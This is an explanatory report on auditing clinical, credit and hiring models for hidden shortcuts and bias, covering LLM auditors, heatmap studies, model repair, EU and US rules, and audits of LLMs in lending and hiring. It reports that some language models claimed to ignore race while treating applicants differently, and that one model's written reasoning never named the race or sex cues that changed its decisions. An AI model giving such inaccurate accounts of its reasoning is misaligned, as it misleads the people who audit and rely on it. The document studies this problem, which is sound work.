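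Clean models drew 17.3 reports per audit, and flawed models drew 10.0. Both groups contained the same mix of model types, so model type can't explain the difference. Liu and Yang do not explain it, but a likely reason is that an auditor that is told to look for problems lists the worst ones it can find. It may leave out a step of 0.15 when the model also has a planted flaw of 1.0, but report the same step in a clean model, where it may be among the worst problems. The instructions allowed an empty list, yet 21 of the 24 audits of clean models reported at least one problem.

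An auditor who doesn't know whether a flaw exists therefore learns very little from the length of the list. The order of the list is not much more reliable. In 11 of the 24 audits of clean models, Liu and Yang tested the model for the first listed problem and could not find it. That problem passed the check in only six audits.

Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 models, 100 of which have a flaw like the planted ones, and gets results at the same rates as Liu and Yang:

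| Rule for calling a model faulty | Flawed models caught, of 100 | Clean models accused, of 900 | Share of accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list contains any problem | 96 or more | 788 | 11% |
| The first problem listed passes the check | 94 | 225 | 29% |

Under the looser rule, an accusation hardly changes the 10% chance that a model is flawed. Checking the first problem makes accusations much more reliable, but most are still wrong. The same check would be right about 92% of the time if three in four models were flawed, as in Liu and Yang's test, but real auditors seldom know this proportion.

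These figures are rough because they depend on only eight clean models. Some of the flaws reported in those models might also be real. "Clean" means only that nobody planted a flaw, and a model trained on data from real patients can still pick up faults, as the pneumonia models did.

Liu and Yang recommend having a program test every reported problem on the model before a person reads the list. This takes more queries but no outcome data. It removes invented problems and lets the auditor set the smallest effect that matters, preferably before seeing the list. Someone with medical knowledge still has to judge the reports that pass.

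A report can also describe the model correctly but be wrong about patients. The language model listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models. Only 11% of them held among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. When Liu and Yang kept only the relationships that also held in the training records, the figure rose to 33%, about the same as the 30% from a simple statistical scan of those records. They conclude that much of what a flexible model learns beyond the well-known risk factors is noise. Such noise may be worth removing for someone looking for shortcuts, but an unexpected pattern in a faithful surrogate isn't necessarily a medical discovery.

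### Flaws that networks learned in training

False alarms were much rarer in an earlier set of experiments. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra smooth neural networks trained on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. With a calculation tool, it recovered the planted relationship in all 39 audits of networks with one and raised no false alarms in 21 audits of networks without one. It did equally well whether or not it could see the weights.

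Part of the difference is probably because smooth networks have no small steps to report. The scoring was also more lenient, because a reported relationship counted as a false alarm only if it was at least 0.5 in log-odds and appeared where the researchers had planted relationships in other networks. The language model still listed three to eight unexpected relationships for each network without a planted one. These were real wiggles in the network's output, but most were too small to count as false alarms.

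In one of these experiments, Liu and Yang altered the training data to leave out many deaths among women farmers over 65, as hospital records easily could if families took dying patients home. The network learned to underestimate this group's risk. The language model identified the group almost exactly in all six audits. A script that searched combinations of conditions also found it, but put the age limit at 70. A small regression tree, fitted to the part of the network's output that an additive model could not explain, missed the group, which made up only about 4% of patients. It singled out patients with unusual laboratory values instead.

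In the stroke test, the researchers added each flaw to a finished model's output. Real shortcuts come from training, and Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) planted theirs that way in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*. Their small networks were trained to decide, using four written rules, whether a radiotherapy request could go to automated planning or needed a physicist. In some training sets, every request that broke the rule protecting the jaw also broke the rule on the maximum dose, so a network could get every training case right while ignoring the jaw. Four networks trained on such sets caught none of the requests that broke only the jaw rule.

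Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 read the rules and the networks' weights, without any tools, and found the planted flaw in 16 of 18 networks. It was less reliable at recognising healthy networks. Of five, it cleared two without prompting and a third only tentatively, after the researchers forced an answer. It raised a false alarm on the fourth and never reached a verdict on the fifth. For a hospital deciding whether to use a network, Nusrat and Nusrat consider the results on healthy networks more important than the hit rate.

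Both misses were *hidden triggers*, flaws that make a network wrong only in narrow circumstances. These networks went wrong only when a structure was missing from the plan and the volume to be treated was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. The researchers then took away the weights and let the language model send up to 150 test requests. It found every other kind of flaw, each tested in one network, but again only one of the three triggers.

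Comparing each network's decisions with the written rules on about 400,000 requests took under a second and separated all the flawed networks from the healthy ones. Lenders and hospitals rarely have this option, because they use predictive models where they cannot write down the right answer for every applicant or patient.

The study also shows that an answer key can be incomplete. Four networks in the pilot had a second flaw that nobody had planted. When a request's only fault was a missing structure, they sent it to automated planning about a quarter of the time. The language model found the planted flaw in all four networks but did not report the second one.

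### Heatmaps and unknown shortcuts

Similar tests on image classifiers several years earlier had more discouraging results. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut the user doesn't already suspect. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In some training sets, they marked the images of one class with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the mark only if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of them to that class.

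The researchers tested three kinds of explanation: heatmaps of the pixels that supposedly mattered, scores for concepts that the user chooses, and lists of influential training images. When the researchers knew what to look for, the heatmaps and concept scores could reveal the tag and the stripes, but they did not reliably reveal the blur. The heatmaps also highlighted the tag in networks that ignored it. On a scale where 1 means identical, their similarity to an ideal heatmap showing only the tag was 0.47 to 0.88 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.41 to 0.81 for networks that did not.

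Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people who weren't warned about possible shortcuts, the median rating for a faulty network was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds, which was lower but not a rejection. The median fell to 2 only among people who knew about the possible shortcuts and also saw the concept scores.

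In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) partly disagreed, arguing that explanations contain useful information that people can't see. They trained a classifier to judge from an explanation whether a network relied on a planted signal. On pictures of simple shapes, the classifier was right 71% to 89% of the time, depending on the signal and the kind of explanation, compared with 50% for guessing. But it had learned from 70 networks with that same signal and 70 without it, and an auditor who doesn't know the flaw has no such examples.

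*Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023) reported better results on chest X-rays with tags, bright lines or covered corners. SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, highlighted the tags very well but the lines poorly. A network designed to be readable did best overall. Some other methods did poorly, and one gave similar results whether or not the network relied on the planted mark. The researchers knew where each mark was and measured whether the explanation covered it, so their results mainly show how well an auditor can confirm a suspicion.

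A larger experiment supports the concern about false alarms. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs. In one training set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark, so it was a useful clue. In a second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had one, so it was useless. A third set had no watermarks. The networks trained on the first set relied on the watermark, as shown by their AUC, which was 0.92 on similar images but 0.79 on images where the watermark was useless.

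All five heatmap methods gave the watermark about twice as much importance as the average part of the image, whichever training set the network had learned from. Whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in its importance. The methods gave it the most importance in networks trained without watermarks. The heatmaps looked much like the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network at all.

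These results weaken a well-known 2019 finding by Lapuschkin and colleagues, who used a heatmap to show that a network recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. When Clark and colleagues tried the same method with the same settings, the heatmap highlighted the watermark even when it had played no part in training. The horse network may well have used its watermark, which appeared more often in some classes than in others, but the heatmap is weak evidence that it did. In their own study, Adebayo and colleagues tested more directly whether a model relied on a mark, by adding the mark to other images and counting how many predictions changed. An auditor can run the same test, but only for a mark they already suspect.

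### When clinicians see the flaw and follow the model

An accurate explanation can also fail to help. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They saw two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions, three of them from a deliberately biased model. The researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to see the predictions alone or with heatmaps.

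In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted signs of low bone density, which is unrelated to pneumonia. A clinician who thought about the heatmap could have inferred that the model was responding to age.

| What clinicians saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy from a baseline of 73.0% |
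|---|---|
| Standard model, predictions only | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, predictions only | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the heatmaps' benefit of about two points was not statistically significant (95% interval from a 2.7-point loss to a 7.2-point gain). Heatmaps may have helped somewhat, but even a 7.2-point gain would not have made up for the harm.

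A smaller study of an ordinary model also found little benefit from heatmaps. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided and 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding heatmaps raised accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered as having a low risk of bias.

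The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study were trying to diagnose patients, and nobody had asked them to look for faults in the model. The dermatologists in DeGrave and Cai's audit of melanoma classifiers were asked to look for faults, and they noticed that the classifiers responded to colour balance and surrounding skin. An auditor is also looking for faults, and so is more likely to find them than a busy clinician. But the researchers in all these studies produced the explanations themselves and had no motive to hide anything, whereas a party that supplies its own surrogate can supply a misleading one.

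## Correcting a model once a shortcut is found

An auditor may have a good surrogate that reveals a penalty on ten postcodes, but editing the surrogate wouldn't change applicants' scores, which come from the network. To remove the penalty, the lender has to change or replace the network. Possible repairs range from changing a single number to switching the model off.

### Editing one term

Additive models are the easiest to repair, because an expert can edit a single term, such as the one for asthma in the pneumonia model. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) introduced a program that lets doctors and data scientists edit the terms' curves on screen. In the paper's example, a doctor selects the part of a pneumonia model's age curve between 81 and 87 and replaces it with a gradual rise. The program immediately recalculates the model's performance and shows which kinds of patients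 the edit affects. It also keeps a history of edits, so users can record their reasons and undo changes.

One of the editing tools forces a curve to move in a single direction. According to *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), a later paper on the program, this tool uses isotonic regression, which finds the closest curve that never reverses. If the original curve has the value $h_b$ in a bin with $n_b$ patients, the new values $g_b$ minimise

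$$\sum_b n_b\,(g_b - h_b)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad g_1 \le g_2 \le \dots$$

Suppose the curve is at 0.5 for 300 patients aged 81 to 83 but drops to 0.1 for 100 patients aged 84 to 86. The tool sets both to 0.4, so the smaller group's value moves three times as far. This edit is sensible if the drop is noise, but it makes the model less accurate for the smaller group if the drop is real.

Removing a shortcut usually makes a model look worse on the old records, because the shortcut predicts well there. A hospital that raised the asthma term would probably see the AUC fall, even though the edited model would be safer for deciding whom to send home. A better test of the edited model uses cases where the shortcut fails, such as patients from a hospital that treats asthma differently. Without such cases, the edit depends on expert judgement, and experts can mistake a real finding for a fault.

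One safeguard is to edit only the curves whose correct shape is well understood. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) does this for an additive model of lateral spread, the sideways movement of ground in an earthquake. After training, the researchers adjust the curves of a few inputs whose physics is known. Doctors and lenders have fewer such curves, because no physical law determines, for example, how much risk a postcode should add.

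### Removing an input and retraining

A neural network has no separate curve for postcode that a lender could edit. The lender can instead delete postcode from the training data and train a new network, which requires the original data and a way to repeat the training. However, the new network can often reconstruct postcode from the remaining inputs.

Suppose that the branch used by residents of the ten postcodes also serves other districts, and that most of the residents work for one large employer. Neither fact alone identifies the residents, but together they nearly do:

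| Applicants who | From the ten postcodes | From elsewhere | Share from the ten postcodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the branch | 1,000 | 1,500 | 40% |
| Work for the employer | 900 | 1,600 | 36% |
| Did both | 900 | 100 | 90% |

If postcode helped predict outcomes in the training data, the new network can recover most of that predictive value by deducting points from people with this branch and this employer. An additive model without pair terms can do something similar. Where the old model added 0.9 to the log-odds for postcode, the new one can add 0.45 for the branch and 0.45 for the employer. People with both still get the full 0.9, and people with only one get a 0.45 penalty they did not have before.

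The old network refused 300 residents only because of their postcode. If 90% of them work for the employer, the new network still refuses 270. It may also refuse about 30 of the 100 outsiders with the same branch and employer, if they otherwise resemble the residents.

To detect any of this, the lender should check whether the remaining inputs can predict postcode, and whether the score moves when a tester changes the branch and employer together. Changing the postcode on an application can't reveal it, because the new network doesn't take postcode as an input. The lender should also compare refusals among the 1,000 residents. The old network refused 500 of them and the new one refuses 470, but it would have refused only 200 if the repair had fully worked.

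The lender could then remove the branch and employer too. But a model with hundreds of inputs usually has other combinations that could replace them, and each removal may also discard some sound information.

### Changing the label or the data

Some faults come from the outcome the model was trained to predict, as with the care-management score that predicted costs. Correcting them requires retraining the model on another outcome that is recorded for the same people and is closer to what the organisation cares about. The new outcome may have its own bias, so the developer should check the retrained model against a third outcome that neither version used in training.

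New data can help when the old records lack the cases that matter. The credit-bureau records used in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) had no outcome for 45% of the applicants in the training set, mainly because lenders had rejected them. Adding more records of this kind would not fill that gap.

The lender in the example could collect the missing repayment data itself by lending to 100 of the 300 residents, chosen at random. Suppose the network predicts that 21% of them will default, but would predict 10% without the postcode deduction. If about ten default, the deduction was unjustified. If about 21 do, the residents were riskier, though the lender would still not know why. A hundred loans would usually be enough to tell these cases apart, but detecting a difference of two percentage points would take nearly 2,000.

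Such a test costs money, and it can take years because the lender has to wait for people to repay or default. In medicine it may be unethical, as the Pittsburgh researchers concluded about randomly sending pneumonia patients home.

### Which tools named the right inputs

Lenders can also search for a less discriminatory alternative, as Upstart's monitor did. This search has usually started with identifying the inputs behind a disparity and removing them. The study by Blattner and colleagues tested both the identification and the removal. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation, collaborated on it with researchers at Stanford's business school. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) gave early results under the same title in a shorter paper in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*.

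Seven companies that sell tools for explaining or managing models took part, including Fiddler, H2O.ai and Zest AI. The researchers added open-source tools such as SHAP and LIME. They trained four models on data about people who applied for credit cards in 2011 and 2012: a logistic regression, a small neural network, a set of boosted trees and a large neural network. The last two used 652 inputs. Some companies also supplied their own models.

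One task was to explain refusals. For each of 3,000 applicants with a predicted default risk above 10%, the tools had to name the four inputs most responsible. Nobody knew the correct answers, so the researchers used two indirect tests. They looked for other applicants with similar values on the four named inputs, who should also have been too risky to accept if those inputs explained the refusal. They also changed the four inputs in the applicant's favour and checked whether the model would now accept the applicant. For the complex models, the average results were:

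| How the four inputs were chosen | Similar applicants accepted | Refused applicants accepted after the change |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest increases in risk | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

LIME was little better than random choice on the complex models, although it did well on the logistic regression. SHAP did worse when a tool ranked inputs by the size of their effect and ignored whether the effect was positive or negative. Such a ranking can list an applicant's strengths as reasons for refusal.

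Changing the four inputs named by the best tool reversed the decision for only 15% of refused applicants. Some refused applicants were far above the threshold, and each of the hundreds of inputs had only a small effect. The researchers also changed the inputs most closely correlated with the named ones. This lowered predicted risk less than changing the inputs that SHAP picked by how much they increased risk, so those tools could distinguish between similar inputs to some extent.

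The other task was to name ten inputs behind the disparity between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones. To test the answers, the researchers reweighted the applicants so that a named input had the same distribution in both groups. They then recalculated the adverse impact ratio, which rose by:

| Model | One named input | One random input | Three named inputs | Three random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
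| Logistic regression | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Small neural network | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Boosted trees | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Large neural network | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

The tools did best when they considered both how much the model relied on an input and how closely the input was related to race. With one input at a time, the SHAP-based tools of this kind beat random choice in 98% of comparisons. Three tools that did not use importance scores beat it in only 19%, and the best of them in 38%. One of the three chose the inputs that best predicted race, regardless of how the lending model used them, so in Tschantz's terms it measured a proxy's capacity but not its use.

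An important weakness of the reweighting test is that it doesn't isolate the effect of the named inputs. When the researchers gave more weight to white applicants with past bankruptcies, for example, they also gave more weight to everything that tends to accompany bankruptcy. Changing only the named inputs had a very different effect. Changing all ten raised the average ratio from 0.57 to 0.84 for the logistic regression but lowered it from 0.63 to 0.51 for the boosted trees, which made the disparity worse. This may be partly because changing one input of a complex model can help some minority applicants and hurt others. On another measure, the standardised gap between the groups' average predictions, the boosted trees improved slightly.

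### Dropping inputs or searching automatically

Four companies then recommended ways to make the models fairer, and the researchers added their own method. Two companies advised dropping inputs they had linked to the disparity. Another recommendation was to reweight the training data so that defaults by minority borrowers counted for less.

The other three methods searched automatically. The researchers' own method, *joint optimisation*, trains a model $f$ to minimise

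$$L(f) + \lambda\,D(f)$$

where $L$ measures prediction error, $D$ measures the disparity between the groups, and $\lambda$ sets how much the disparity counts. Raising $\lambda$ step by step produces a range of models, from the most accurate to the fairest. Another method combined joint optimisation with *adversarial debiasing*, in which a separate model looks for disparities during training and feeds the results back. The third tried many combinations of inputs and training settings without using race, leaving the lender to compare the resulting models afterwards.

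Dropping inputs worked badly for the boosted trees. The better of the two recommendations reduced the disparity but made the model much less accurate, and the other made it less accurate and no fairer. Reweighting hardly changed anything, possibly because it used only four different weights.

The automatic searches did much better. If a lender accepted everyone with a predicted risk below 20%, the fairest model from each search would have these approximate approval rates:

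| Model | Black and Hispanic applicants | White applicants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 56% | 78% | 0.72 |
| Fairest model, search A | 66% | 80% | 0.83 |
| Fairest model, search B | 67% | 78% | 0.86 |
| Fairest model, search C | 76% | 86% | 0.88 |

Search C's model approved more people in both groups, so part of its gain came from looser lending. Blattner and colleagues report that all three models also approved more minority applicants who went on to default. Their error figures aren't entirely reliable, because one model supposedly reduced wrongful refusals of minority applicants by 23 percentage points, which is more than the starting rate of about 20%. In general, the automatic methods raised the ratio by about 0.10 but lowered AUC by about 0.025.

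Dropping inputs looked somewhat better for the logistic regression, partly because the researchers let other inputs replace the ones they dropped. It again gave inconsistent results on the companies' own models.

The gains from automatic search also held on a test set with more minority applicants and a larger gap in default rates. When companies repeated the search on new data without information about race, achieving the same improvement in fairness lowered AUC by only another 0.01 to 0.02.

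The reason for the difference is probably the same as in the postcode example. When a developer drops an input, others can replace it, whereas a search that penalises the disparity penalises it whichever inputs cause it. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) concludes that the most powerful ways to improve fairness did not necessarily begin with explaining the model.

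But a fairer model can still contain a shortcut. If both groups used the branch in the factory town equally, the branch code would not add to the disparity between them, so a search for smaller disparities could leave it in. The search might instead weaken a sound predictor on which the groups happened to differ. The lender should repeat the original tests on whichever model it chooses. Finding a fairer model also doesn't settle how much accuracy a lender should give up, which Upstart and its monitor never agreed on.

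The study has other limits. The researchers could compare the tools with one another and with random choice, but not establish which inputs caused a refusal or disparity. The credit bureau hid the names of some inputs, so the companies could not always judge whether a relationship made sense. The models had gone through less testing and revision than a lender would normally require, and the researchers estimated race from names and addresses. The evidence against dropping inputs from these models comes from only two companies' recommendations, so a more careful choice of inputs might have worked better.

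### Withdrawing the model

Withdrawing a model makes sense when nobody can repair it or confirm that a repair worked. The replacement may be an older scorecard or people's unaided judgement. Either may have similar faults, so the organisation should run the same tests on the replacement and compare its results across groups.

Whoever corrects a model should also confirm that no one still receives the old model's scores, because organisations can keep using it after a better version is released. More than 100 were still using Epic's first sepsis model three years after the second came out. The new model should not learn to copy the old model's decisions, which Earnest's newer model allegedly did.

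### Who can order a repair in Europe

The EU's AI Act treats models that assess people's creditworthiness or evaluate job candidates as high-risk. According to European Commission guidance, this includes tools that recommend candidates to employers. The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply to these systems in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed this to 2 December 2027. For AI in medical devices, the rules apply from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

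Once the rules apply, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks them must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, according to the European Commission's *Article 20* page. The provider must also inform the organisations that use it.

National authorities can also order repairs. Once an authority finds that a system breaks the Act, the company has at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it, according to the European Commission's *Article 79* page. That may be enough time to edit a term or retrain a model, but not to collect two years of repayment data, so a company that needs such data to fix a fault might have to withdraw its model first. This power dates from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, but authorities cannot enforce high-risk requirements that do not yet apply.

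Under *Article 82*, an authority must also require action on a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. This could include a system with a shortcut that the required checks missed. Authorities can inspect documentation, data sets and source code, according to the European Commission, so they would not have to rely on a surrogate model.

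The high-risk rules leave a substantial gap for older models because they will cover a system already in use before they take effect only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A private lender could therefore avoid these rules by leaving a faulty old model unchanged, but might become subject to them by replacing it with a redesigned one.

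The 2026 regulation also makes repairs easier to check by letting more companies use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias where strictly necessary. Previously, the Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems.

European Commission guidance classifies a public authority's tool as high-risk if it determines who is eligible for preventive screening. A tool that only identifies people who need preventive care is not classified as high-risk, provided that nobody uses its results to set priorities. A care-management score that determines who gets extra help would be closer to the high-risk case.

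### American rules for clinical tools

In the United States, the duty to act falls partly on hospitals. In 2024 the federal health department issued a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination by health programmes that receive federal money. From May 2025, the rule required these programmes to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

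The duty to look for such tools might not cover a score that predicts costs without using any of these inputs, even if the score disadvantages black patients. The rule's general ban on discrimination would still apply. The duty also might not cover an asthma shortcut that endangered patients without disadvantaging a protected group.

The Food and Drug Administration can order the recall of a medical device that is likely to cause serious harm or death. But the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision software from the definition of a device, including certain tools whose reasoning a doctor can review independently. The agency can therefore order the recall of a black-box risk score but may not be able to do so for a readable one with the same purpose.

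## Auditing language models and other large systems

The lender's network takes a fixed list of inputs, which an auditor can examine one at a time. If the lender replaces it with a language model that reads whole applications, there is no such list. The language model may respond to a name, a spelling mistake or an alumni club, and deleting the postcode achieves little if the applicant's letter mentions a local church. Its output also depends on the *prompt*, the text that contains the lender's instructions and the application. An audit therefore covers the language model and its prompt together, and a lender that rewrites its instructions is in effect using a different model from the one audited.

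Some kinds of evidence carry over to language models better than others. Comparing results across groups (e) works as before, and changing one detail (c) works for any phrase in the text. Training a readable model on the same data (b) is rarely practical, because a language model learns from a vast body of text rather than a table of past loans. Reading the model (d) means interpreting billions of weights, though an auditor can also read the reasons the model writes for its decisions. Fitting a surrogate (a) is still possible, but the auditor first has to choose which facts to vary.

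### Surrogates of heart-risk estimates

*Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) fitted surrogates to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now several generations old. The main task was to estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease.

The researchers chose 20 established risk factors, such as age, smoking and blood pressure, and drew each one separately from a broad distribution to create 20,000 invented patients. They described each patient in sentences, asked each language model for the risk ten times, and fitted a linear model to the answers:

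$$\hat{y} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_{20} x_{20}$$

As with TREPAN, drawing each input separately can produce impossible cases, but it also keeps the risk factors uncorrelated. The coefficient for smoking therefore estimates how much the answer would change, on average, if the auditor changed only that fact. In this design, a surrogate (a) provides much the same evidence as a large set of one-change tests (c).

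Most coefficients had the same sign for all three models. The coefficient for waist-hip ratio was nine times as large for Claude as for GPT-4, but neither was large enough to matter much. Raising the ratio by 0.1 added about 0.4 percentage points to Claude's estimate and 0.04 to GPT-4's. Gemini's estimates fell as uric acid rose, which contradicts medical evidence, but by less than 0.05 points per unit.

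Han and colleagues then applied the surrogates to 357,113 participants in UK Biobank, a long-running British health study. Within ten years, 6.4% of them had a heart attack or an ischaemic stroke. The researchers measured how often each surrogate ranked people in the right order of risk, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The surrogates scored 0.732 to 0.740, slightly better than two standard risk calculators, which scored about 0.726 and 0.720. The surrogates were less accurate at predicting how many people would have a heart attack or stroke. GPT-4's surrogate predicted an average risk of 13.7%, about twice the actual rate, though one of the standard calculators averaged 14.2%.

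This test measured the surrogates' accuracy but not their fidelity to the language models. Han and colleagues ran only the surrogates on the UK Biobank records, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-4 would have given these people the same estimates. In a separate experiment on kidney function, the language models' answers clustered around particular values, while the surrogates' answers were spread smoothly. Han and colleagues count the smoothness as an advantage, and it may be one for a hospital that wants a risk calculator. For an auditor, however, it is a discrepancy between the surrogate and the model that doctors would consult.

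The kidney experiment produced the more important finding. Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from age, sex and creatinine, a waste product. An equation from 2009 also multiplied the result for Black patients by 1.159, an adjustment that scientists have since rejected. Han and colleagues gave the language models these facts and the patient's race, then fitted an equation of the same form:

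| Source of the estimate | Multiplier for Black patients |
|---|---|
| Rejected 2009 equation | 1.159 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 |

With Claude's multiplier, a Black patient would get an estimate of 61 if an otherwise identical white patient got 50. Doctors commonly treat a persistent value below 60 as a sign of chronic kidney disease, so the Black patient's disease might go undiagnosed.

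The researchers found this with the surrogate because they already suspected race and included it as an input. Han and colleagues acknowledge that finding no such problem does not show that a model is free of one, since the auditor may have left out the relevant input.

Each surrogate also describes a language model only under the prompt that produced its data. The coefficients could change if a hospital pasted in a doctor's notes, added a treatment guideline or asked the model for an explanation before giving a number. Han and colleagues argue that their method depends little on wording, but they left other prompting strategies to future work. They found similar trends when they tried different sets of risk factors with GPT-4, which is some evidence of stability.

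### Mortgage decisions

Most audits of language models in lending and hiring change one detail of the input at a time instead of fitting a surrogate model. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind on mortgages in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*. They took real applications, varied the applicant's race and credit score, and asked language models for a decision and an interest rate. According to the 2025 version, Black applicants needed a credit score about 52 points higher than white applicants to have the same chance of approval. The gap in approval rates was 8.5 percentage points for applicants with average credit scores and 13.3 for those with low scores.

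In the main test, the researchers stated the applicant's race, which a real lender would not do. But disparities also appeared when they signalled race only through names or cities with larger or smaller Black populations. GPT-4 Turbo, the main model in the study, had generated a statement that it relied on objective criteria and took no account of personal characteristics. When the researchers added an instruction to "use no bias", the approval gap disappeared and the gap in interest rates fell from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points.

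Later work suggests that such instructions are unreliable. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) used 8,373 real applications from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They gave each application to four small open models twice, once unchanged and once with figures for a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area. Only the neighbourhood's percentage of minority residents and its relative income changed, and the researchers matched the incomes to within 10%.

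The table shows how many percentage points more often each model refused the minority-neighbourhood version, averaged across states and groups:

| Model | No extra instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told to act as a fair-lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | Near 0 | 1.8 |

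None of the instructions helped all four models, and the examiner role made three of them worse. Without extra instructions, the largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the altered ones.

These gaps may be larger than a lender would see. The prompts had no credit scores, which could have outweighed the neighbourhood, and every application was one that a real lender had refused. The prompt format also differed from the one used in the models' training, which may have made the instructions against bias less effective. A lender could remove the minority percentage from the prompt, but Bowen and colleagues' results for cities suggest that the location alone might still affect the models' output.

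### Hiring decisions

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that instructions against bias worked in simple tests but failed in more realistic ones. The study gave language models real résumés under different names, warned them against discrimination, and asked whether to interview each candidate. When the prompts included little other information, the gaps in interview rates by race and gender were close to zero. Adding a company's name, location and description of its culture produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. For Mistral Small, the gap between Black and white candidates rose from 2 points to 11.

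The gaps were hard to predict. Three leading commercial models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when asked for only a yes-or-no answer on each candidate for a job at Meta. Asking for reasoning first removed the gap, and telling the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. The gaps remained when the researchers deleted the praise of diversity from Meta's description of itself, which had been one possible cause.

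Karvonen and Marks also tested a proxy for race by removing the names and adding a line about an alumni network at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or at Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse. Morehouse is also the college at issue in the Workday lawsuit, where the plaintiffs allege the opposite effect. Workday's features are different software from the models in the study, so findings about one can't replace a test of the other.

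Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, compared 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who were identical except for a typically Black or typically white name. Only pairs with different answers affect the result. If the white candidate alone gets an interview in $b$ of $n$ pairs, and the Black candidate alone in $c$ of them, the gap is

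$$\Delta = \frac{b - c}{n}$$

For GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, $b$ was 953 and $c$ was 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of white candidates. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black candidates, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and none significantly favoured white candidates. The pattern for sex was similar. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a change between generations of models, but one model is weak evidence about all the models released in 2023.

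The largest gap in favour of Black candidates, 3.0 points, came from Llama-3.1-8B, the same model that was much more likely to refuse mortgages in minority neighbourhoods. The two studies differ in task, cue and prompt format, and any of these could explain the reversal. An audit of a language model's hiring decisions therefore can't show that the model is fair in lending, or even in hiring with a different prompt.

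### Whether the stated reasons name the cause

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may not reveal the logic behind a biased decision. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the researchers changed the candidate's apparent race or sex. The model's reasoning did not mention race or sex in any of the 63 cases.

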